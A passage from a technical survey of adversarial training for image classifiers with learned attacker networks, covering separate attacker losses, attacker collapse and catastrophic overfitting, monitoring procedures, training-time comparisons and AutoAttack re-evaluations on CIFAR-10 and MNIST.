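In the linear example with weights (2, 1), suppose the best available generator gets the second value wrong by 0.2. Its attack then lowers the margin by 0.2 less than the worst perturbation would. The margin is linear, so L is zero, and the printed bound would put this shortfall at zero. With the corrected term, halving the generator's error only halves its contribution to the gap, instead of cutting it to a quarter. Neither version of the bound covers joint training, because every classifier update can move the worst perturbation and increase η for the current generator.

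### Separate losses for attacker and classifier

The theory above assumes that the attacker and classifier should play over the same loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue against this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The defender's goal is a low error rate, which has no useful gradient because each prediction is either right or wrong. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error rate, so the classifier can soundly minimize it, since a low bound forces the error rate to be low. Maximizing the bound is not sound for the attacker, because the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause a mistake, as an earlier example showed.

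The mismatch grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a perturbation can leave the correct class with a probability just above 1/1,000 and every other class with a lower one. The classifier is then still correct, though its cross-entropy loss is about 6.9. Another perturbation can make it misclassify the input with a loss of only 0.71, by giving the correct class a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51.

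Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker the negative margin, which is the score $f_\theta(\cdot)_j$ of a wrong class j minus the score of the correct class:

$$\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big],\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big]$$

If the largest negative margin is above zero, the perturbation δ* causes a mistake; if it is below zero, no allowed perturbation does. The attacker can therefore use gradients to maximize the error rate directly, while the classifier still trains on cross-entropy. The BETA attack searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result. On CIFAR-10, a ten-step attack requires nine searches, or 90 gradient computations, per image.

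The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ResNet-18. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
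| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, a classifier trained with ten-step BETA is no more robust than one trained with PGD, even though BETA training computes nine times as many gradients. But its robustness hardly falls by the end of training, while the PGD-trained classifier loses over six points under PGD-40, a late decline known as robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute this decline to the attacker's improper loss. The results fit that explanation but don't isolate the loss as the cause, because BETA training also changes how thorough the search is.

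When used to test robustness, 30-step BETA came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack on nine leading classifiers. Targeted APGD, one of AutoAttack's components, came equally close in 30 steps.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, use a related idea to prove that the whole training process converges. Their attacker is PGD rather than a learned network, and it maximizes a lower bound on the classifier's error, obtained by reflecting the loss about the origin. The guarantee holds for two-layer networks of any width and from any starting weights, but it assumes that a straight boundary can separate the classes.

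The argument for separate losses does not depend on how the attacker searches, although neither Robey and colleagues nor Mianjy and Arora train an attacker network. The argument partly answers Wang and Yu's objection to the early method of Lee and colleagues, in which the two networks had different objectives. An attacker that tries to make the classifier err may be more useful than one that plays a zero-sum game. With separate losses, however, F no longer describes both sides, so the minimax inequality and the conditions for swapping the order of play no longer apply as they stand.

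## How the attacker collapses, and what prevents it

Attacker collapse happens when the learned attacker stops producing perturbations that challenge the current classifier. It is easy to mistake for success because the classifier's loss on altered images falls, as it would if the classifier were becoming robust. The attacker may lag behind the classifier, produce nearly the same pattern for every image, or get stuck with outputs that barely change during training. The classifier may also change in a way that makes the attack uninformative, even though adversarial examples still exist. These failures have different signs and need different remedies, but one can lead to another.

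### An attacker that lags behind

A lagging attacker produces perturbations that would have worked on an earlier classifier. The developer can detect the lag by freezing the classifier and training the attacker alone. If the attacker was lagging, its loss climbs quickly. Wang and Yu addressed this problem by giving the attacker several steps for each classifier step. They say that raising the number from 5 to 25 made the MNIST classifier more robust, but they don't give figures.

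Their finished CIFAR-10 classifier fell to 53.68% accuracy against a newly trained image-based attacker. It kept 85.91% against a new attacker that received only random noise and 81.46% against one that received only the label. Joint training had therefore taught it to resist general patterns, which work well on undefended classifiers, much better than perturbations fitted to each image. This could have happened because the attacker in joint training lagged behind the classifier or because it stopped using the image.

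### One pattern for every image

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) shows why a classifier learns so little from a single pattern. Suppose the attacker adds (−0.1, +0.1) to every image, whatever its label. Every score falls by 0.3, and the classifier can cancel this by adding 0.3 to its bias, the constant term in the score. The weights have not changed, so the worst perturbation still removes 0.3 from the margin. Wang and Yu's method discourages this shortcut because its loss also includes clean images, and the higher bias reduces the margin on those labelled −1. L2L's loss doesn't include clean images, so it lacks this penalty.

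A simple check is to swap the perturbations among images of the same class. If the loss hardly falls, the attacker barely uses the image.

Baluja and Fischer's soccer-ball attacker failed in this way against a fixed classifier. For joint training, the evidence is indirect. Wang and Yu's classifiers were about equally robust whether the attacker received the image, the label or noise. Wang and Yu suggest that the attackers' similar output layers may be the reason, but an image-based attacker that had learned to ignore the image would give the same result. They also trained new attackers against a fixed PGD-trained classifier. The label-only attacker, which can produce just ten patterns, reduced accuracy to 70.15%, while the image-based one reduced it to 71.26%, so receiving the image gave no advantage.

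To track variety during training, Baytaş and Deb made 100 altered versions of each CIFAR-10 test image at 174 checkpoints and measured how far the classifier's features moved from those of the clean image. The average distance shrank as training went on, but its spread across the 100 versions stayed about the same, so the generator was not producing the same pattern regardless of the noise. However, this generator never receives the image, so a given noise input produces the same perturbation for every image.

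Xiong and Hsieh's recurrent optimizer cannot produce a fixed pattern, because it receives only gradients and has no bias terms.

### Outputs that stop responding

For an attacker that ends in a tanh layer, write a for the number that enters the tanh for one pixel. The perturbation and its slope are

$$\delta = \epsilon\tanh(a), \qquad \frac{d\delta}{da} = \epsilon\,\big(1-\tanh^2(a)\big)$$

The slope falls from ε at a = 0 to about 0.0013ε at a = 4, where the perturbation is 0.9993ε. Any gradient that reaches the attacker's parameters through this pixel shrinks by the same factor.

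Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier changes so that the best value for this pixel is now −ε. The loss rises by 1 for every ε that the pixel moves in that direction, and the attacker adjusts a directly with a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from a = 1, the perturbation changes sign after 15 updates. Starting from a = 4, it takes about 3,750 updates, which is almost ten passes through CIFAR-10 with 128 images per batch. During most of that time the perturbation barely changes, so the classifier can learn to ignore it.

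Large outputs are not harmful in themselves, since the worst perturbation for a linear classifier puts every value at the edge of the budget. They become harmful when a value has to change sign and can't. Saturation therefore shows up as a large share of values that stay at the limit with the same sign while the classifier changes.

The example overstates the problem for some attackers. If the attacker receives the gradient g and computes a = 40g, then a changes from 4 to −4 when g changes from 0.1 to −0.1, without any change to φ. Jiang and colleagues also train L2L's attacker with Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so updates keep roughly their normal size if all the gradients shrink together. But the pixels share their parameters, so the few unsaturated pixels may then determine most of each update.

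Baytaş and Deb replaced the tanh layer with clipping because of saturation, but they did not report results for both versions, so it is unclear how much saturation had reduced robustness.

### When the attack becomes uninformative

The best-documented failure occurs in single-step adversarial training, where the attacker is FGSM and has no parameters. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples and found that it classified FGSM images much more accurately than clean ones. They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label. In the linear example, images labelled +1 always get (−0.1, +0.1) and images labelled −1 always get the reverse. A network can learn to classify the altered images by recognizing these patterns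 instead of using the pictures.

They define an example as having leaked its label if the classifier gets it right when the attack used the correct label, but wrong when the attack did not. The effect vanished with attacks that don't use the correct label. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is less predictable. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without correct labels. Its alternative explanation is that after single-step training, a small move along the gradient at the clean image can lower the loss instead of raising it.

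Single-step training left a network vulnerable to iterative attacks even when the training attack did not use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues trained their main network on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely. With a budget of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly under this attack but only 1.5% under its iterative version. An ordinarily trained network classified 0.7% correctly under the iterative attack.

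Tramèr and colleagues explained why training does not correct this. A sufficiently flexible network can reach a global minimum of the training objective either by becoming robust or by distorting the loss surface to weaken the attack.

They examined the network Kurakin and colleagues trained. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02 for this network and 0.13 for an ordinary one, where 1 means the perturbations point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. This network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, so the loss surface had not just become flat. It misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples made with its own gradients but 36.3% of those made on a separate undefended network, a warning sign of gradient masking.

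On CIFAR-10, the failure can be sudden. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) credits Wong, Rice and Kolter with naming it catastrophic overfitting in 2020. Wong and colleagues found that a large random start made FGSM training work, but only in short runs. According to Jia and colleagues' work on stored starting points, Andriushchenko and Flammarion then showed that a random start cannot prevent the collapse and proposed a regularizer that keeps gradients aligned. Li and colleagues trained with random starts for longer, using 25 different seeds, and every run collapsed by epoch 70.

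Jia and colleagues measured how often the training attack fooled the classifier. The success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 for plain FGSM and at epoch 74 for FGSM with a random start. Two-step PGD still fooled the classifier on some images after 110 epochs.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed curve. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan retrained the classifier, saving it and a running average of its weights every 100 batches.

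| Checkpoint | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Clean accuracy | Cosine similarity to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one before the collapse | 44% | 73% | 0.82 |
| 100 batches later | 11% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Averaged weights, throughout | 44–46% | not given | 0.75–0.83 |

Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and the classifier kept resisting FGSM, so the usual training metrics did not reveal the problem. More frequent measurements showed that the cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Checking once per epoch would usually miss this warning.

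Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the whole path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. This is direct evidence for the concern that the amortization gap can become very large while the training loss barely changes, in which case the gradient does little to restore robustness.

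Other recent work returns to the idea behind label leaking. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the classifier overfits to the attack's pattern much as a backdoored network responds to a hidden trigger. LIET (2025), one of the strongest fast methods in Pan's comparison, works by eliminating label information. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as more common in single-step training but not limited to it.

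### What carries over to learned attackers

Some evidence suggests that a classifier can also weaken a learned attacker. On SVHN, the classifier that Wang and Yu trained with an image-based attacker scored 96.34% on clean images and 91.51% under FGSM, but 37.97% under ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between FGSM and PGD was 28.5 points for their method and 6.5 points for PGD training. Much of their classifiers' resistance therefore worked only against one-step attacks. PGD still lowered accuracy, so the gradients were not completely masked.

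L2L's image-only version has near-zero accuracy under PGD, which looks like catastrophic overfitting. This accuracy was measured on the finished classifier, so it doesn't show whether robustness collapsed suddenly during training or never developed.

The sudden collapse, the early fall in cosine similarity and the robust running average are all findings about FGSM. They apply to learned attackers only by analogy, and the analogy might fail because the two kinds of attacker use gradients at different points. FGSM follows the gradient at its starting point even when that gradient has become misleading. A learned attacker is trained with the classifier's gradient at the altered image, which may lie outside the misleading region, so the attacker can learn to compensate. It loses this advantage if the classifier's scores grow so large that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero everywhere nearby.

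Label leaking is also only an analogy for now. Any attacker that receives the gradient of the loss receives information about the label. Wang and Yu's label-only attacker is the extreme case, since each of its ten patterns identifies a class. The classifier trained against it could have learned the patterns, yet it was slightly more robust under PGD than the one trained against the image-based attacker. Perhaps the patterns changed too often for the classifier to rely on them.

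### How well the remedies are tested

The table lists comparisons that come closest to isolating each remedy.

| Remedy | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning rates | none known | unknown |
| Gradient penalty on the classifier | Hamm and Mehra, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | large gain at the largest MNIST budget, almost none on CIFAR-10 |
| Entropy term | Dong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | helps up to a point, then hurts |
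| Gradient input | Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 51.17% under PGD-20 with it, 0.01% without |
| Final gradient step | none known | unknown |
| Occasional PGD batches | Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | classifier recovers from collapse, tested only with FGSM |

Researchers often give the attacker and classifier separate learning rates, but they set them in contradictory ways. Lee and colleagues made the attacker's rate far lower than the classifier's. In L2L, the attacker's rate rises relative to the classifier's late in training, because only the classifier's rate falls. Methods also differ in how often they update each network. FGSM-SDI updates its attacker much less often than its classifier, while Wang and Yu's method updates its attacker much more often. How fast the attacker should learn probably depends on whether it receives the gradient.

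Different rates alone do not stop the two networks from cycling. In the game with loss uv, let the classifier's step size be p and the attacker's q. One alternating round multiplies the pair (u, v) by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-pq & -p \\ q & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is (1 − pq) + pq = 1 for any p and q, so the round preserves areas. As long as pq is below 4, the pair keeps circling the saddle point and never settles there. The two rates change only the speed and shape of the path.

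A gradient penalty shrinks that path. Its effect on real training is less clear, because Wang and Yu report no run without the penalty, and Hamm and Mehra's penalty may also have made the classifier robust directly.

The evidence for diversity is also mixed. Dong and colleagues' entropy term discourages saturation as well as repeated patterns, so their results don't separate the two effects. Baytaş and Deb's attacker usually maximizes a distance between clean and altered features. When they had it maximize cross-entropy instead, the classifier's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 48.16% to 42.28% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.53% to 29.29% on SVHN. They think the feature distance works better partly because it produces more varied perturbations, but the experiment changed the attacker's whole objective, and they did not report how varied each attacker's perturbations were. Tramèr and colleagues found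 that randomly masking parts of the input during single-step training on MNIST sometimes prevented overfitting to the attack, presumably by varying the perturbations.

Giving a learned attacker the classifier's gradients as input is the best-supported way to prevent collapse. It directly reduces the attacker's lag behind the classifier and lets a saturated output change sign. Gradient input isn't necessary, as Wang and Yu showed with an image-based attacker, and it offers less protection when the classifier's gradients become misleading.

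Adding a gradient step after the network is not enough to prevent collapse, since FGSM-SDI's image-only version had that step and still failed. The missing experiment is to train a classifier on the full generator's output without the FGSM step.

Training on occasional PGD batches is the most direct way to address misleading gradients. Li and colleagues check accuracy under PGD on a held-out batch after every 20 training batches. If accuracy has fallen by more than ten points, they train on ten-step PGD examples for the next 20 batches. Random-start FGSM training without this rule collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Plain FGSM training with the rule collapsed several times but recovered each time, and adding a random start made the collapses rarer. Li and colleagues also found that in successful runs of ordinary random-start training, the classifier sometimes lost its robustness and regained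 it within a few batches. A collapsed classifier evidently stays close to a robust one for a while. The same rule should work with a learned attacker, but the methods described so far don't use it.

Pan instead resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. The test used a single-step method with additional regularizers, which collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four runs with it. Timing was critical on one seed, where a threshold of eight points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and accuracy ended at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without detection, gave 49.99%, so the benefit came from the averaged weights.

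The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually deteriorate too. Jia and colleagues similarly found in their 2023 review that averaging weights did not improve random-start FGSM training, because the average included weights from after the attack had become weak. A developer using a learned attacker would probably also have to restore an earlier version of the attacker, since the current one has adapted to the collapsed classifier.

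### Monitoring the attacker

A developer can detect most of these failures by regularly comparing the learned attacker with PGD on the same training images. The following procedure combines measurements from the work above.

1. Every 50 batches, freeze both networks and take the current training batch. Ten-step PGD on one batch in 50 adds only a fifth of a gradient computation per training batch. Use a separate random-number generator, because Pan found that adding measurements could change which runs collapsed.
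2. Compute the average loss on the clean images, on the learned attacker's images, and on images altered by PGD with a random start and at least ten steps.
3. Divide the learned attacker's loss by PGD's. A falling ratio means the attacker is getting weaker relative to PGD. If the attacker's loss drops below the clean loss, its perturbations are helping the classifier, possibly by leaking labels.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two perturbations of each image, and average the results. The trend matters more than the level, which was 0.13 for Tramèr and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network and about 0.8 for Pan's classifier before it collapsed.
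5. Measure how much the perturbations vary across images, separately for each class, and do the same for PGD.
6. On a small fixed set of images, record the share of output values within 1% of the budget's limit, and how many of them have changed sign since the last check.

For step 5, a convenient measure is

$$V = 1-\frac{\big\|\bar{\delta}\big\|_2^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\delta_i\|_2^2}$$

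where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average of the n perturbations. V is 0 if they are all identical and close to 1 if they are unrelated. An attacker with ten unrelated patterns, one per class, would score about 0.9 on a mixed batch but 0 within each class, which is why the classes need separate measurements.

If the loss ratio falls, the developer can train a copy of the attacker against the frozen classifier for a few hundred updates. If the copy recovers quickly, that suggests lag, and the developer can give the attacker more steps. If it doesn't recover, a low V suggests that the attacker has settled on a common pattern, and values stuck at the limit suggest saturation.

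Misleading gradients are harder to detect because they can also weaken the PGD search used for comparison. During the collapse Pan reports, measured accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the classifier. An occasional check should therefore use many more steps, a different loss, or a black-box attack such as Square Attack. Testing on images outside the training set also helps, but it doesn't guarantee detection. In one of Pan's runs, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high even though robustness on the test set had disappeared.

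## Training time

Some learned attackers make adversarial training faster than PGD does, while others make it slower. Most of the difference comes from how many times each training step runs the attacker and the model it attacks.

### Passes per training step

One backward pass through the classifier can provide the gradients for updating both networks' parameters, θ and φ, so training the attacker can add fewer passes than if the two updates were computed separately.

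The table counts passes per classifier update, assuming that the code reuses results where it can. The range for the recurrent optimizer also includes the count without reuse.

| Training method | Classifier pairs | Attacker forward passes | Attacker backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| L2L, image only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
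| L2L, image and gradient | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| L2L, two steps | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ADT with a generator | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM-SDI | 3.1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| LAS-AT | about 4 to 16 | about 1 | about 0.03 |
| A², ten cells | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Recurrent optimizer, ten steps | 11 to 21 | 10 | 10 |

FGSM-SDI's count is fractional because its generator is updated only every 20th step. On those steps the algorithm builds the attack twice, once to update the generator and once to train the classifier, which adds two classifier pairs. LAS-AT's strategy updates take more computation because of the trial step and the extra attack in the score, but averaged over 40 steps, they add only about 0.3 pairs per step. ADT's generators take two gradients as input, and updating them requires one more pair. The version without a generator requires 36 pairs.

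An attacker that doesn't take a gradient as input doesn't always reduce the number of passes through the classifier. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Yu's method takes five attacker steps for each classifier step, and each attacker step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. The clean images, the altered images and the gradient penalty bring the total to at least eight forward-backward pairs per classifier step.

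### Measured times

The table gives reported training times on CIFAR-10. The last column shows each time divided by the time for the same training with a hand-designed PGD search, as measured in the same paper. This baseline is TRADES for RNN-TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) for A².

| Method | Classifier | Hardware | Time | Relative to PGD search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2L, image only | WideResNet-34-10 | one 2080 Ti | 293.7 s per epoch | 0.22 |
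| L2L, image and gradient | WideResNet-34-10 | one 2080 Ti | 617.5 s per epoch | 0.47 |
| L2L, two steps | WideResNet-34-10 | one 2080 Ti | 805.1 s per epoch | 0.61 |
| FGSM-SDI | ResNet-18 | one V100 | 83 min in total | 0.31 |
| AWP with A² | WideResNet-34 | RTX 3090 | 970 s per epoch | 1.05 |
| RNN-Adv | VGG-16 | four 1080 Ti | 268.5 s per epoch | 2.20 |
| RNN-TRADES | VGG-16 | four 1080 Ti | 443.5 s per epoch | 2.34 |
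| L2L-DA | VGG-16 | four 1080 Ti | 1,972.4 s per epoch | 16.1 |

On the machine that Jiang and colleagues used, an epoch took 106.5 seconds with ordinary training and 1,310.8 seconds with PGD training. L2L's gradient attacker reduces the number of forward and backward passes through the classifier from eleven pairs per batch to two, but it cuts the training time only by about half. Two pairs per batch should take about 213 seconds an epoch, so the attacker and other overhead took roughly 400 seconds.

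The number of passes doesn't fully explain L2L's training times. Giving the image-only attacker the gradient added 324 seconds, although one pair of passes through the classifier takes about 107 seconds. Going from one step to two added only 188 seconds, even though it requires another pair of passes through each network. The code for the gradient version may repeat some passes. The slim attacker, which is less reliable, cut the time per epoch from about 620 to 480 seconds.

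PGD with fewer steps would also save time. Each PGD step added about 120 seconds per epoch in these measurements, so L2L's gradient attacker takes about as long as four-step PGD, and the two-step version about as long as six-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps, which would take about 950 seconds per epoch here. The gradient attacker takes about a third less time than that, and the two-step version about 15% less. Jiang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include PGD training with the same time budget, so it doesn't show whether L2L makes better use of the time than PGD with fewer steps.

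Xiong and Hsieh's recurrent optimizer has only 120 parameters, but it more than doubles the training time, from 122.2 to 268.5 seconds per epoch. The optimizer's own arithmetic can hardly explain the increase, because applying 120 weights to each of an image's 3,072 values takes about 370,000 multiplications per step, a tiny fraction of the number in a pass through VGG-16.

Extra classifier passes are a more likely cause. As written, the algorithm computes the loss at each new image to train the optimizer, and the next step needs the gradient at that same image. Code that computes the two separately makes about 20 forward and 21 backward passes per classifier update, compared with eleven of each for PGD. That ratio of 1.9 is close to the measured 2.2. Code that saved and reused each gradient could need only eleven passes of each kind, if it ignored second derivatives. Much of the extra time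 may therefore be avoidable.

A² has about 7.9 million parameters, 17% as many as its classifier, but Xu and colleagues found that its ten-step attack took only 7% longer than ten-step PGD (157.6 seconds versus 147.1). Most of these parameters are in the matrices that turn a gradient into a query, and A² uses each matrix only once per image. A convolutional attacker applies its weights at every pixel, so it can need much more computation with fewer parameters. L2L-DA's generator has only about 501,000 parameters, but training with it took 16 times as long as PGD training.

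### Why times from different papers don't form a ranking

L2L's gradient attacker takes half as long as PGD training on the same machine, while RNN-Adv takes twice as long. RNN-Adv's reported time is shorter (268.5 seconds, against 617.5 for L2L), but Xiong and Hsieh trained a much smaller classifier and used four GPUs instead of one. Hardware matters even when the classifier is the same. An epoch of PGD training on WideResNet-34-10 took 1,311 seconds on Jiang and colleagues' 2080 Ti and about 1,044 on the V100 that Jia and colleagues used for FGSM-SDI.

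Dividing each training time by that of a PGD baseline removes only some of these differences. The attacker takes up a smaller share of the time when the classifier is larger. FGSM-SDI was 3.2 times as fast as PGD training on ResNet-18 and 3.6 times as fast on WideResNet-34-10. The baselines also vary. On ResNet-18, PGD training took 5.2 times as long as random-start FGSM in Jia and colleagues' experiments and 3.7 times as long in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026). The benchmark runs over twenty fast training methods in one codebase with the same network and schedule, but none uses an attacker network.

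The training time of free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, depends heavily on how epochs are counted. The method trains on the same batch several times in a row. Each backward pass gives both the gradient for θ and the gradient for the perturbation, so the attack needs no passes of its own. Developers normally divide the number of epochs by the number of repeats, m, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. Jia and colleagues kept all 110 epochs with m = 8, and free training took 215 minutes, about 80% as long as PGD. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it took 1,979 seconds, 28% as long as PGD.

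### Cheap methods without an attacker network

Jia and colleagues timed several methods on a single V100 GPU, training a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs with each, so their results are the best test of how well pass counts predict training time.

| Training method | Classifier pairs | Minutes | Minutes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 51 | 25.5 |
| PGD, two steps | 3 | 77 | 25.7 |
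| FGSM-SDI | 3.1 | 83 | 26.8 |
| PGD, four steps | 5 | 119 | 23.8 |
| Free training, m = 8, all epochs | 8 | 215 | 26.9 |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 | 265 | 24.1 |

The time per pair of classifier passes hardly varies, so these passes account for nearly all the training time. FGSM-SDI takes six minutes longer than two-step PGD, and about half of that comes from its extra 0.1 pairs. The generator adds little time because it is small and rarely trains. FGSM-SDI uses more classifier pairs than L2L's gradient attacker, but it saves more time relative to PGD than L2L's attacker does.

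Random-start FGSM, the 2020 method of Wong, Rice and Kolter, is faster than FGSM-SDI. On Jia and colleagues' 30-epoch schedule, where catastrophic overfitting didn't occur, it took 15 minutes, compared with 23 for FGSM-SDI and 71 for ten-step PGD. Shortening the schedule can save as much time as changing the attacker. PGD on the short schedule was quicker than FGSM-SDI on the long one, and its classifier was only about a point less robust under AutoAttack.

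Starting FGSM from stored perturbations also saves time. Jia and colleagues' later paper on this approach reports a training time of 0.9 hours with stored starts alone, the same as with random starts. Adding the regularizer raised this to 1.2 hours, and averaging the weights added no measurable time. FGSM-SDI took 1.4 hours and was slightly less robust under AutoAttack. On ImageNet the times were proportionally closer, at 63.7 hours for the stored-start method and 66.8 for FGSM-SDI.

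However, stored starts use more memory. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, an earlier version of the method used 2.54 GB at its peak, compared with 1.39 GB for random-start FGSM. Storing two numbers per colour value for CIFAR-10 would account for about that difference. Storing just one per colour value for ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, at 224 by 224 pixels, would take about 770 GB at standard precision. Neither a generator nor a start taken from the previous batch requires storing anything for each image.

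Among newer methods, LIET took 2,605 seconds in the benchmark, compared with 7,027 for PGD training with weight averaging, and came within about half a point of it under AutoAttack. *SORA* adapts the step size, as Xiong and Hsieh's line search did, but without extra passes. Let g be the gradient at the random start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after the attack step. The classifier's own update produces g′ if its backward pass continues to the input. The method keeps a running average v of the ratio below and uses it to set the largest step for the next batch:

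$$\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\, \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

The ratio v is the slope of the loss along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. If the loss is roughly quadratic and a step of size α₀ reduces the slope to 60% of its starting value, the slope reaches zero at 2.5α₀, which is the step size the formula gives. When v reaches 1, the slope has not fallen, and the formula gives the largest permitted step. Each colour value then gets a random step size between 0 and α*, so the attack distance varies. The method needs two classifier pairs, the same as random-start FGSM.

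Developers can also reduce computation by training without the attack for some epochs. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with ordinary training and switch to adversarial training later. They report that this cuts computation by 8% to 25% with comparable or better robustness. Compared with ten-step PGD, an ordinary epoch saves ten of every eleven pairs of forward and backward passes, so a 25% saving means replacing a little over a quarter of the epochs. The same change would save less with a learned attacker that needs little computation. With FGSM-SDI, for example, an ordinary epoch would save about two of every three pairs.

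### When the extra network is worth it

A learned attacker saves time when it is small and replaces most of the steps of a long PGD search. FGSM-SDI is the clearest case, taking about a third as long as ten-step PGD with similar robustness. It was also faster and more robust than four-step PGD. L2L's gradient attacker saves time too, but running its larger network takes up much of the time saved.

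Attackers that compute a gradient at every step can make the attack stronger but not faster. A² offers the best trade-off among them, because it adds only about 5% to the training time. LAS-AT's time depends mostly on how many PGD steps its strategy network chooses. RNN-Adv is harder to justify, because on VGG-16 it took 268.5 seconds per epoch, while TRADES took 189.4 and improved robustness over PGD training by more than twice as much. L2L-DA took far longer than either, and in Xiong and Hsieh's tests its classifiers were less robust than PGD-trained ones on both datasets.

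Simpler methods, such as LIET or stored starts with a regularizer, are now the better first choice for a developer who wants both speed and robustness. A learned start could still be useful when there isn't enough memory to store perturbations, but nobody seems to have timed one against the newest single-step methods in the same codebase.

Tuning can also cancel out the time saved. *SORA* makes this point about fast methods in general. An attacker network adds more settings to tune, namely its learning rate, size and update interval. Three trial runs of FGSM-SDI would take 249 minutes, almost as long as one run of ten-step PGD.

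## Robustness against attacks not used in training

Most of the robust accuracies given so far come from PGD and CW attacks that each method's own developers chose and ran. AutoAttack provides a common test, but only some classifiers trained with a learned attacker have been tested with it. Other groups seem to have re-tested only two of the methods, L2L and L2L-DA. Dong and colleagues ran L2L themselves and measured 48.55% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with the 51.17% that its developers reported.

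### L2L-DA

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one of them, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13. The table shows the results relevant to learned attackers. The PGD-trained classifiers are from Mądry and colleagues.

| Classifier | Dataset and network | Developers' figure | AutoAttack | Drop |
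|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2L-DA | MNIST | 94.61% | 87.99% | 6.62 |
| PGD adversarial training | MNIST | 89.62% | 88.50% | 1.12 |
| L2L-DA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 37.40% | 34.95% | 2.45 |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |

On MNIST, L2L-DA was reported to lead PGD training by five points, but in the test it trails by half a point. Square Attack, a black-box random search, accounts for almost all of this change. It left L2L-DA with 88.00% accuracy, while the strongest of the three gradient-based attacks left 93.56%. This gap of 5.6 points is the largest among the nine MNIST classifiers in the test. Square Attack was also stronger than the gradient-based attacks against the PGD-trained classifier, but only by two points. A black-box attack that beats white-box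 ones is a warning sign of masked gradients. L2L-DA's generator uses the classifier's gradient at every step, so training could have lowered the classifier's loss partly by making that gradient less useful.

On CIFAR-10, the drop is slightly smaller than for PGD training, so the reported figure was not unusually inflated. The accuracy is low, but ResNet-20 is a much smaller network than WideResNet-34-10, so the two rows don't show which training method is better.

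Xiong and Hsieh removed that difference by training both methods on the same networks. They used the published L2L-DA code with its recommended settings and ran each method five times. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under any of their five attacks.

| Network | Training method | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | CW | L2L-DA's attacker | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
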